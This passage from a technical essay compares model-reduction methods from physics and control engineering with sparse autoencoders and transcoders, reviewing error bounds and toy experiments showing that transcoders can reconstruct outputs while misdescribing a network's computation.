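It rebuilds an approximate full state from the modes, advances that state with the true rule, and projects the result back onto the modes. Decoding an SAE code, running a layer and encoding the result follows the same steps.

The true next value of z also depends on the part of x that the modes leave out, and engineers call this the closure problem. Suppose the reduced model keeps a number a and discards a number b, and the true rule is

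a_next = 0.5a + 0.4b

b_next = 0.5a + 0.5b

If a starts at 1 and b at 0, the true values of a are 1, 0.5 and 0.45. A model that ignores b gives 1, 0.5 and 0.25. It is correct after the first step, but during that step a adds 0.5 to b, and on the second step b adds 0.2 back to a.

In the 1960s the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori worked out the exact correction for systems of this kind. In the example, writing b in terms of its own history eliminates it from the equation for a:

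a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + 0.2a(t−1) + 0.1a(t−2) + 0.05a(t−3) + … + 0.4 × 0.5ᵗ × b(0)

The term 0.5a(t) is the simple reduced model. The terms with earlier values of a are a memory, which accounts for how those values affect a through the discarded number b. The last term depends on the unknown starting value of b, and modellers often treat it as noise. So a reduced model can be exact without tracking b if it includes enough of a's past values and the starting value of b is known. For large non-linear systems, however, computing the memory terms can be as hard as running the original simulation.

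Here the memory halves with every step, which lets one cut it off after a few terms. A transformer offers no such assurance. Each layer has its own weights, so every pair of layers would need its own coefficient. And whatever a code omits stays in the residual stream unless later blocks cancel it. A cross-layer transcoder does have terms of the right form, since a feature that reads at one layer can write to all later ones. But its training fits the outputs of the MLP blocks, and nothing in that objective asks for this correction. (The comparison is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.)

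### When two histories share a reduced state

A missing memory puts a floor under the error. Yu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, study cheap modules that replace several steps of a network. Suppose two histories lead to the same reduced state but have different outcomes, y and y′. A deterministic model that reads only the reduced state must make the same prediction ŷ for both. By the triangle inequality,

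‖y − y′‖ ≤ ‖y − ŷ‖ + ‖ŷ − y′‖

so at least one of the two errors is half the distance between the outcomes or more. Better training can't remove this error, because the information is missing from the model's input.

One of Yu and colleagues' examples has two operations, doubling a number and adding one to it. A summary records that each operation ran once but omits the order. Starting from 3, doubling first gives 7 and adding first gives 8. The best guess from the summary is 7.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way.

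The toy SAE from the first section has the same defect. It gives the activations (1.5, 0.87) and (1.5, −0.87) the same code. If a later layer outputs the second number, the two outputs are about 1.73 apart, and any model that uses only the code is wrong by at least 0.87 on one of them.

Training a model to minimise the average squared error pulls its prediction towards the outcome of the more common history. If one history is a million times as common as the other, the prediction lands almost exactly on the common history's outcome, and nearly all the error falls on the rare one. The average squared error is then only about a millionth of the squared distance between the outcomes. As Yu and colleagues point out, a model could output probabilities instead of a single prediction, but no one could tell from them which history had occurred.

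### Variance is not importance

POD's average squared reconstruction error exactly equals the total variance along the discarded modes, and no other choice of the same number of directions gives a smaller error. *Sparse POD Mode Selection and Manifold Dimensionality Reduction with Neural Networks* (Koike, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of POD. Turbulent flows spread their variance over so many modes that a few modes reconstruct them badly. Modes with little variance can also be essential to what the flow does next, for example to how it loses energy. The paper's method selects modes while training a neural network decoder, and on one turbulent flow it cut the reconstruction error by 51 to 78 per cent compared with earlier polynomial methods. This addresses the first weakness more directly than the second, because the method still selects modes by how well they help to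 reconstruct the state.

A two-number example shows how far variance and importance can diverge. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, with variances 100 and 1, and let the output be

y = 0.01x₁ + 5x₂

The output's variance is 0.01² × 100 + 5² × 1 = 0.01 + 25, and almost all of it comes from x₂.

| Discarded number | Input variance kept | Output variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 99% | 0.04% |
| x₁ | 1% | 99.96% |

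A reconstruction that leaves out x₂ loses nearly everything that matters, yet its fraction of variance unexplained is only 0.01, which would be excellent for an SAE. SAEs are more flexible than POD because they use different directions for each activation, but their reconstruction loss is the same squared error, so it too can be small when the reconstruction omits an important low-variance direction.

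Training on the model's outputs instead can reveal which directions matter, but only for inputs like those in the training data. Yu and colleagues replaced several blocks of a language model with 1.7 billion parameters with a simple module. They trained one version of the module to reproduce the blocks' output and another to improve the model's next-token predictions. On text like the training data, the second version's cross-entropy was lower by 0.19, so it gave the correct token about 21 per cent more probability on (geometric) average. On text from a different distribution, the first version did better in all nine comparisons.

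### Balanced truncation

Control engineers rank directions by both how strongly inputs drive the state along them and how strongly they affect later outputs. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* explains that the effect on outputs is not enough by itself. A direction may have hardly any effect on the outputs per unit of movement, yet the state may move so far along it that it can't safely be dropped.

The method applies to linear systems of the form

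x_next = Ax + Bu

y = Mx

where u is the input at each step and y is the output. It changes coordinates so that the two quantities are equal for each coordinate. Their shared values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, are the Hankel singular values, and *balanced truncation* drops the coordinates where they are smallest. For a system with a single state, x_next = ax + bu and y = mx, the value is |bm| ÷ (1 − a²). Treating x₁ and x₂ from the last example as two such systems, with a = 0 and inputs of variance 1, gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for x₁ and 1 × 5 = 5 for x₂. The balanced ranking therefore keeps x₂, while POD would keep x₁.

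Its guarantee for a model that keeps r coordinates out of n is

size of output error ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ) × size of input

where "size" is the square root of the sum of squares over all time. If the discarded values are 0.1 and 0.05, the output error is at most 0.3 times the size of the input. *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) credits this bound to Enns in 1984 and notes that it is exact when the model drops only one distinct singular value. *On the Input-Output Behavior of a Geothermal Energy Storage* (2022) gives a physical reading of the sum: it is the output energy lost when every balanced coordinate starts at one and no further input arrives. The great attraction is that an engineer can calculate the bound before running the reduced model on any input. No comparable bound comes with an SAE.

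The guarantee requires a linear system whose matrices stay the same at every step and whose disturbances die out. *Model Reduction of Linear Dynamical Systems via Balancing for Bayesian Inference* (2021) adds that the state must start at zero. If we treat a transformer's layers as the steps, all these requirements fail. The layers are non-linear, each has its own weights, and a disturbance in the residual stream need not die out. The initial state is the token's vector, where all the information enters, so it isn't zero.

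Some variants of balanced truncation fit neural networks more closely. *Numerical computation and new output bounds for time-limited balanced truncation* (2019) treats a finite number of steps, which suits a stack of 26 layers better, but its bound needs extra terms for the cut-off and still assumes fixed linear rules. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) applies balanced truncation to state space models, which are neural networks built around linear systems of the required kind. The bound covers each linear system separately but not the non-linear steps between them. One could also replace a transformer with its linear approximation around a single prompt, but a bound for that approximation would be of little use for other prompts.

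### How errors grow from layer to layer

A weaker bound does cover non-linear layers with different weights. Let f be a layer and g its reduced version. Let h be the true activation entering the layer, and ĥ the activation in the reduced model. Adding and subtracting f(ĥ) splits the error after the layer into two parts:

‖f(h) − g(ĥ)‖ ≤ ‖f(h) − f(ĥ)‖ + ‖f(ĥ) − g(ĥ)‖

The part ‖f(h) − f(ĥ)‖ is the old error after passing through the true layer. If the layer has amplification factor L, meaning that it never enlarges a difference between two inputs by more than L times, this part is at most L times the old error. The part ‖f(ĥ) − g(ĥ)‖ is the new error made at this layer. If it never exceeds δ, then

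e(l+1) ≤ L·e(l) + δ

and after N layers, from a correct start,

e(N) ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴺ⁻¹)

With 26 layers and δ = 0.05, the result depends almost entirely on L:

| Amplification factor L | Bound after 26 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 1.5 | about 3,800 |

A spliced model makes only one error, so its bound is lower. An error of 0.05 that passes through 25 further layers with L = 1.1 grows to at most 0.54.

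Yu and colleagues derive the same formula and stress that the limit δ has to hold at ĥ, the activations that the *reduced* model reaches. Transcoders usually train on activations from the original network, so their errors on the altered activations inside a replacement model may be larger than those measured in training. The formula also needs a limit that holds at every activation involved, so an average error is not enough.

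Finding L is just as difficult. A block's output is added to its input, so if an MLP has amplification factor K, the triangle inequality gives a bound of 1 + K for their sum, which is never below 1. If the MLP returns −0.5h for an input h, then K is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, but the layer's actual output is 0.5h, so it halves every error. Bounds assembled block by block don't account for this cancellation. Standard attention has no finite amplification factor unless the size of the activations is limited.

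The factor also describes the worst direction, which may not be typical. Consider a linear layer that triples differences along one direction out of 2,304 and halves them along all others. Its L is 3, but a random error shrinks to about half its length. An SAE's errors aren't random, so we can't assume either number applies to them. We have to measure how much a trained language model amplifies them.

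Some networks also contain abrupt switches. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores several sub-networks, called experts, and runs only the k with the highest scores. When two scores are nearly tied, a tiny error can change which expert runs, and no finite L bounds the resulting change in output. Yu and colleagues show that the choice stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the last expert chosen and the first one left out. This assumes that the chosen experts all have room for the token. An auditor could check the gap for each prompt.

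### Computing the worst case directly

For small networks, software can avoid these loose estimates and bound the largest output difference between two whole networks. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε on every input in a chosen set. To find ε, they merge the two networks into one whose final layer subtracts one output from the other. A verification program then computes a region that contains every possible output of the merged network, and ε is the distance from zero to the farthest point in that region.

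The method was tested on networks from ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each original network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and was compressed to two layers of 10. If the compressed network meets a safety requirement with a margin of at least ε, the original meets it too. This proved the original safe in 18 of 27 cases. In three of the other nine, the original was unsafe, so no sound method could have proved it safe. In the remaining six, the original was safe, but ε was too large for a proof. It ranged from 0.037 to 0.18, compared with at most 0.026 in the 18 successful cases.

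Checking a compressed network took at most 1.3 seconds, compared with more than eight minutes for the slowest original. But finding ε requires analysing a merged network that contains the original, so the method saves time mainly when the same ε is reused to check many requirements. The original networks have 300 hidden neurons each, whereas a single MLP block of a language model has thousands. Despite its name, Xiang and Shao's definition also compares only final outputs, so it can't certify mechanistic faithfulness.

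### How large an accurate summary must be

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, study how small an accurate model can be. Their models divide a system's states into finitely many cells and record which cells can follow which. They prove a lower bound on the number of cells needed for a given average accuracy. For a fixed number of steps, this bound grows exponentially with the dimension n of the state. Halving the typical distance between the model's paths and the true ones multiplies the bound by 2ⁿ, which is 4 in two dimensions and about a million in twenty. In one of their examples, a simple chaotic system, the lower bound on the squared distance is about half of what the best possible model achieves, so it is fairly tight.

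The theorem covers deterministic systems that receive no inputs, and an SAE code with exact feature strengths is not a finite list of cells, although a code that gives only the feature names is. With 60 features active from a dictionary of 262,144, there are about 2⁸⁰⁸ possible lists of names, so a list carries at most 808 bits. If the activations formed a Gaussian cloud that spread equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the names alone would leave at least 61 per cent of the variance unexplained, whatever the dictionary. This estimate is an inference from the general theory of lossy compression, on which Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer build. Real activations are far from evenly spread, and an auditor may care about only a few of their consequences, so the real limit is less severe. The estimate still shows why a readable list can work only if the network's activations have a great deal of structure.

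### Scale-aware interpretability

Some researchers hope that physics can supply both that structure and the missing bounds. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda based on renormalisation, which explains why physicists can predict a magnet's behaviour without tracking every atom. Each round of renormalisation averages over the finest remaining details, then rescales the rest so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Effects that grow from round to round are called *relevant*, and those that shrink are called *irrelevant*. These researchers hope that a few relevant effects determine the behaviour of interest.

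Greenspan and colleagues envisage a tool that would take a set of features, a coarse-to-fine scale for ordering them, a cutoff on that scale, and some outputs to preserve within an error budget. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a limit on the influence of everything it left out. They call the central property *separation of scales*. Given the coarse description, no change confined to the neglected part may alter the chosen output by more than ε, even if the change is rare and potentially catastrophic. This is close to lumpability with a tolerance, in which a group may contain different states if their consequences differ by no more than ε.

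They regard SAEs as the most scalable and principled tools now available for finding features. They also see something like a change of scale when the dictionary grows, as a single "scientist" feature may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. But SAEs don't meet the requirements they set. Different training runs can produce different features, a dictionary can miss important ones, and a feature may turn out to be divisible. There is also no guarantee that the features reflect the network's computation, and no limit on the effect of what they leave out.

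Greenspan and colleagues cite two newer designs as evidence that networks organise features from coarse to fine. Matryoshka SAEs train a series of increasingly large nested dictionaries, and the small ones learn coarse features. Matching pursuit SAEs repeatedly pick the feature that best explains what remains of an activation, and the early picks tend to be coarse. Greenspan and colleagues argue that this agreement makes it more likely that the ordering belongs to the network itself. However, both designs are built to explain as much of the activation as possible with limited capacity, which favours broad, common features regardless of how the network uses them. In the two-number example, the same objective would put x₁ first and leave x₂ among the neglected details, even though changing x₂ by one unit moves the output by 5. The ordering would be better evidence if it also predicted how strongly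 each feature affects the outputs.

So far the agenda has no theorem establishing separation of scales for a trained transformer. Greenspan and colleagues leave both of their main goals, a toy model of renormalisation and a general-purpose tool, to future work. They acknowledge that the right scale is unknown and that guarantees from idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones. Their title refers to worst-case guarantees, but in a footnote they call a strict limit the ideal and say they think a probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable. The difference matters when someone may be choosing inputs to cause harm, because they can look for the improbable cases where a probabilistic bound fails.

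For now, Greenspan and colleagues suggest testing whether changes along neglected directions leave the outputs nearly unaffected. This test is weak if the changes are random. Suppose a neuron responds only when a change of length 1 has a component of at least 0.2 along one direction. An SAE code can leave 2,244 dimensions free. A random change within them typically has a component of about 0.02 along that direction, and its chance of reaching 0.2 is less than one in a hundred billion billion. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink as the description gets coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour. A deliberate search for damaging changes has a much better chance of finding one, but a search that finds nothing doesn't establish a value for ε.

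## Tests on small networks whose computation is known

Nobody knows the true steps of a large language model's computation, so researchers can't check a transcoder's description against them. They instead run this check on small networks whose weights they have set by hand or trained to be readable. If a method reconstructs such a simple network well but misdescribes its computation, good reconstruction doesn't show that its descriptions of larger networks are correct.

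### A feature the network doesn't have

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a network that turns a list of numbers into their absolute values. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

For xᵢ = −0.6, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.6. Each number in a training input was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. On these inputs the transcoder learned almost exactly the right features, two for each number.

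Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature, which recognises p and outputs p:

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, p · x is 3 on the repeated input, so the feature has the value 1 and contributes exactly (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The feature is 0 when the first three numbers add up to 2 or less. The network has no such feature and treats p like any other input. But the correct description of p needs three active features, while a description using this feature needs only one, so its sparsity penalty is lower.

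The features for the first three numbers also changed, rotating so that p no longer activated them. Each therefore came to depend on the other two numbers as well. For example, if the feature for x₁ becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), it outputs 0 on p and is still correct when x₁ is the only non-zero number of the three. But on (0.8, 0.6, 0) it gives 0.2 instead of 0.8. If most numbers are usually zero, such inputs are rare and barely affect the average error.

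To find out when this happens, Olah measured memorisation by taking the length of a feature's contribution on p along the direction of p and subtracting the contribution's largest single component. The memorising feature contributes (1, 1, 1), which gives √3 − 1, or 0.73. A correct feature contributes (1, 0, 0), which gives 0.58 − 1. This is negative, so it counts as zero. Olah calls the measure crude, but it clearly showed that memorisation depended on the product of how often p was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

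The transcoder's outputs match the network's on nearly all the training data, but its intermediate steps don't. Both causes of this mismatch are also present when researchers train transcoders on language models, because ordinary text contains many repeated passages and every transcoder is under pressure to be sparse. However, a language model may well have memorised some of those passages, in which case a memorising feature describes it correctly. The examples that activate the feature look the same whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did, so an auditor would have to examine the model to find out.

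### Comparing derivatives

The Jacobian, which lists how much each output responds to each input, does distinguish the two cases here. In the original network, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.01 raises y₁ by 0.01 and leaves the other outputs alone. The memorising feature with λ = 1 raises y₁, y₂ and y₃ by 0.01 each. Olah therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

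The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between all entries of the two Jacobians. For activations of 2,304 numbers, each Jacobian has about 5.3 million entries, far too many to compute for every token. Instead, one can pick a random direction v and compare only how the two outputs change along it. Averaging this comparison over many random directions, with suitable scaling, gives the same penalty using a small fraction of the computation.

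With the penalty, the memorising feature disappeared. The features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated, so the repair was not quite complete.

Olah describes two ways Jacobian matching could go wrong. First, a transcoder can get the derivatives right artificially, by using features with large weights and large negative offsets. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) is only 0.01 at x = 1, so a penalty on activation size barely affects it, but its slope there is 100. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable. If the network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain one strong response from the active feature and nine weak ones that are side effects of sharing. A good description would omit the weak ones. Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

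*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies the same comparison to a real model, Gemma 3 4B. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is about 0.3, where 1 would mean they are identical apart from scale. Nearly all of that similarity comes from features that each copy a single MLP neuron. The remaining features together reach about 0.05.

The score of 0.3 is hard to interpret alone. No sparse replacement can score 1, but in the later layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons scores at least as well without any training. The score of 0.05 is more worrying because it belongs to the features that justify training a transcoder, since an auditor could read single neurons without one. These features help reproduce the MLP's output, but they hardly reflect how that output responds to small changes in the input.

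### A two-step computation described as one step

Olah argues that there is a limit to how much an ordinary transcoder's computation can differ from the network's, because the transcoder has to produce the right vector after every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to match in memory contents after every operation would probably be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because a feature that reads at an early layer can write to the output of a later one.

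Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested what happens to this freedom in a network that they built by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if the two values differ. The first of its two MLP layers has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

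The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

On the input (1, −1, −1, 1), e and h are 1 and f and g are 0, so i is 1. If only one pair differs, the four neurons add up to 1 and i is 0. Each of the nine values has its own place in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly, using about two active features in the first layer and none in the second. Eight first-layer features performed the whole computation as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is "true" and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected a pair with equal values and cancelled the corresponding outputs.

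According to this description, the answer comes directly from the inputs, but in the network it comes from e, f, g and h. Setting e to zero on the input (1, −1, −1, 1) lowers the network's sum to 1 and changes i to 0. According to the transcoder's account, i doesn't depend on e and should stay at 1. So the vectors and outputs match on every possible input, but the steps and the predicted effects of interventions are wrong.

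Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, also reconstructed everything perfectly, and the second one correctly read only e, f, g and h. The per-layer design didn't guarantee this, because a, b, c and d are still in the residual stream at that point and the transcoder could have read them.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

When the answer is "true", the original network has three active neurons, two in the first layer and one in the second, while the lookup table needs only one active feature. Once a feature is active in the first layer, it is penalized little or not at all for also writing to later layers. TopK transcoders don't penalize the extra decoders because they limit only the number of active features.

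Some other designs also penalize the length of a feature's decoder vectors, but they first concatenate the vectors for all layers into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √N. The penalty for one feature writing to 16 layers is then 4, whereas the total for 16 separate features, each writing to one layer, would be 16.

The size of the dictionary sets a limit on such shortcuts. Suppose the network checked m pairs instead of two. The two-step method would need 2m + 1 neurons, while a lookup table with one feature for each "true" input would need 2ᵐ features. For 10 pairs that is 21 neurons against 1,024 features, which a typical dictionary could hold. For 20 pairs it is 41 against more than a million. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in realistic settings. A transcoder only has to cover the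 combinations that its training data contains, however, so a shortcut could still be the cheapest description of common inputs and fail on rare ones. (This last point is an inference from the arithmetic. The toy network has no rare inputs on which to test it.)

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to penalize each layer's decoder separately, so that a feature writing to N layers is penalized N times, but they hadn't tried it. A reader who tried it on transcoders for the Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. One possible reason is that the new penalty stops favoring shortcuts but doesn't reward the correct steps. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five layers, an 80-layer network would need about 400 decoders instead of 3,240, but a transcoder could still skip steps within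 those five layers.

### Indirect evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If training penalizes extra decoders only lightly, a cross-layer transcoder for a real language model should concentrate its active features in the early layers. Lange and colleagues trained one on GPT-2 small and found that L0, the average number of active features per token, was often more than three times as high in the first layer as in later layers. When they trained per-layer transcoders jointly on the same data, L0 was similar across layers. This makes it unlikely that the early layers of GPT-2 simply need more features.

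They also traced which features contributed to the top-ranked next token in Gemma 2 2B, over several dozen prompts. Nearly all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder, but it built up steadily through the network when they used per-layer transcoders. The two types of transcoder came from different teams, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast.

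Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders led to quite different explanations of the same prediction by Gemma 2 2B. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer transcoders showed two groups of active features. One promotes any form of the word "sell", and the other recognises lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model appears to use general grammar with a memorised correction added. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb-list features, and it explained the prediction as pure memorisation.

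The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers turned the features negative, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and a test on an invented licence gave a similar result. These tests show that the features can influence the prediction, but they don't prove that the model normally relies on them here. Lange and colleagues concede that the cross-layer transcoder may be right and that the per-layer ones may show an intermediate step the model doesn't take.

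Later results only partly support the argument about cheap decoders. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the total at 360 active features per token across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base and let training divide them among the layers. Layer 3 got 13.8 features, although its output is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer got 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues regard the high number in the early layers as consistent with the argument. But layer 16, which is among the hardest to reconstruct, got the most features, 14.4. Cheap decoders may therefore shift some features towards the start of a network, but in this model they didn't collapse everything into the first layer as they did in the toy example.

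*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds a preliminary result from two cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in the layer it reads from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This could be a sign of shortcuts, but it could also be intended, since cross-layer transcoders are meant to capture concepts that several layers build together and no single neuron represents.

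Lange and colleagues propose a causal test to separate these possibilities. Cutting the connection between layers should leave the behaviour intact if the layers merely add to the same concept, but destroy the behaviour if a later layer transforms what an earlier one computed. This test is easy in the toy network because each value has its own dimension, whereas in a language model researchers would first have to find the connection to cut.

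### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

One reader of the study wanted to see inputs on which the toy network and its transcoder give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. A simple one-step formula shows what such a test could reveal. On the original 16 inputs, i equals the sum of the four terms

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

with one term for each choice of signs. On the input (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), the original network computes e = 2 and so i = 1. The one-step formula gives 0. (The trained transcoder's features are more complicated than this, so its outputs on that input may differ.)

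The same reader cared about unfaithful descriptions only if they led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Georg Lange agreed that the test was worth running but said that faithfulness requires more than passing it. For example, two networks could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. A description of how one network multiplies would be false of the other, even though their outputs would always match.

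The reader's standard is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs. An auditor usually wants more, because switching off a step or monitoring it for signs of deception requires the step to exist in the network, as the example of setting e to zero shows. The two standards are hard to separate in practice because nobody can test a language model on every input.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole function, and asked whether a one-layer description was unfaithful. Lange replied that the original network uses two steps, so no one-step description can be faithful, however well it reconstructs the outputs. In Lange's view, a cross-layer transcoder is meant to help us learn how the model solved the task. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange answered that such misses aren't accidents,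 because the sparsity penalty makes transcoders more likely to miss features in the middle layers. The toy network supports this claim about the penalty. How often this happens in large models is still unknown, and Lange said that more case studies were under way.

### A small language model with known vectors

The networks so far process a handful of numbers. For a test on natural language, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. The block's output is then exactly a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron and each scaled by that neuron's activation. SAEs assume that activations have this structure, and here they do by construction.

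The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. One, for example, responds to the moral at the end of a story. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and then used the descriptions to predict when each neuron would be active. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the output of the middle layer, giving both the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. For each of the network's true vectors, they found the closest feature direction in the trained dictionary and measured the cosine similarity. They repeated the comparison with other settings, averaging over three training runs each time:

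| Active features and design | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, TopK | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 4, TopK | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 16, TopK | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 8, BatchTopK | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 8, Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The errors are normalised squared errors. BatchTopK shares the active features across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than others. With the correct settings, the SAE's error was 3.8 times the transcoder's, and the transcoder's features were closer to the true vectors in every row.

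This is surprising at first, because the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, while the transcoder has to predict that vector from the block's input. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result to the training objective. An SAE can reach a low error with features that are geometrically convenient but unrelated to the computation. A transcoder has to reproduce the block's behaviour, which rules out many of those solutions.

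The transcoder may instead have done better because it has the same form as the block it imitates. Both multiply by a matrix, keep the largest results and multiply by another matrix, so a perfect transcoder exists. A perfect SAE may not exist, because even if its decoder held all the true vectors, its encoder would have to identify in a single pass which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors made up the sum. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the transcoder also did better with 4 or 16 active features and with the other designs, where its form no longer matches exactly. Even then, the transcoder is much closer in form to this block than to the MLPs of most language models, in which many neurons are active at once. That may be why its advantage in reconstruction isn't consistent in large models.

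Both methods reproduce the vectors well but are far from recovering the pieces that add up to them. Even the transcoder, which leaves about 1 per cent of the output unexplained, has an average cosine similarity of only 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. A set of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24. The average counts all neurons equally, while the error depends mostly on those that are often active, so the often-active neurons may have better matches than the average suggests.

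*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similar gap for an MLP block taken from Gemma 3 4B. A "student" block with the same design and number of neurons (10,240) was trained to imitate the original and explained 97.7 per cent of the variance, but only 73 per cent of the original neurons had a close match in the student, or 52 per cent by a stricter criterion. A student with an eighth as many neurons explained 85 per cent of the variance. Fewer than 1 per cent of the original neurons had their own match in this smaller student, although it had enough neurons to match an eighth of them.

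One neuron in the original network responds to the bracket that opens an aside. No neuron in a narrower student network matches it, even though the student's architecture would have allowed an exact copy. The student gets a similar result from neurons that respond to dashes, to commas and line breaks, and to digits, each of which pushes the output in roughly the right direction.

### When worse features reconstruct better

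In the table above, allowing too few active features (a low L0) worsened the match with the true vectors, while allowing too many slightly improved it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the harm from a low L0 in *Sparse but Wrong* and found that the resulting incorrect features can give a better reconstruction than the correct ones would.

Suppose, for example, that feature A is always active at strength 1, and feature B is active half the time, also at strength 1. The activations are then (1, 0) and (1, 1). If an SAE may use only one feature at a time, the correct dictionary, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0) at best, which gives a squared error of 1 on half the inputs. A dictionary with one feature for A and another for the mixture of A and B makes no error, but it has no feature for B alone.

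Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with artificial activations made from 50 perpendicular features, of which about 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed features that tend to occur together, and its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a correct dictionary with the same limit. With an L0 of 18, which was too high, the SAE also mixed features, but many of the features it learned were still correct.

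In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the SAE with the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8, and training still moved it away from that dictionary. If one feature tended to occur with the others, their learned directions came to include some of its direction. If it tended to be absent when they were present, they included a negative amount of it. The paper proves that whenever L0 is below the true value, some small changes to the correct dictionary reduce the error, so training will find them.

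This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest error at a given L0. At low L0, such a plot would rank the perfect SAE below one that had learned the wrong features, because the wrong features reconstruct the vectors more accurately.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. In the artificial data, the feature directions of a trained SAE overlap least when L0 is correct, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average overlap as a guide to the correct L0 in language models. In one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near that value were also the best for predicting labelled properties of the text from a few features. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If overlap is a reliable guide, many of the short feature lists that auditors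 find convenient contain mixed features.

The guide is better at ruling out L0 values that are much too low than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of L0. In another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some features and too low for others, so there may be no single correct value for a whole SAE. The experiment shows that reconstruction error can favour the wrong directions. But because the artificial features are independent of any computation, it can't establish that a language model computes with the directions an SAE finds at an L0 of 200.

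## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

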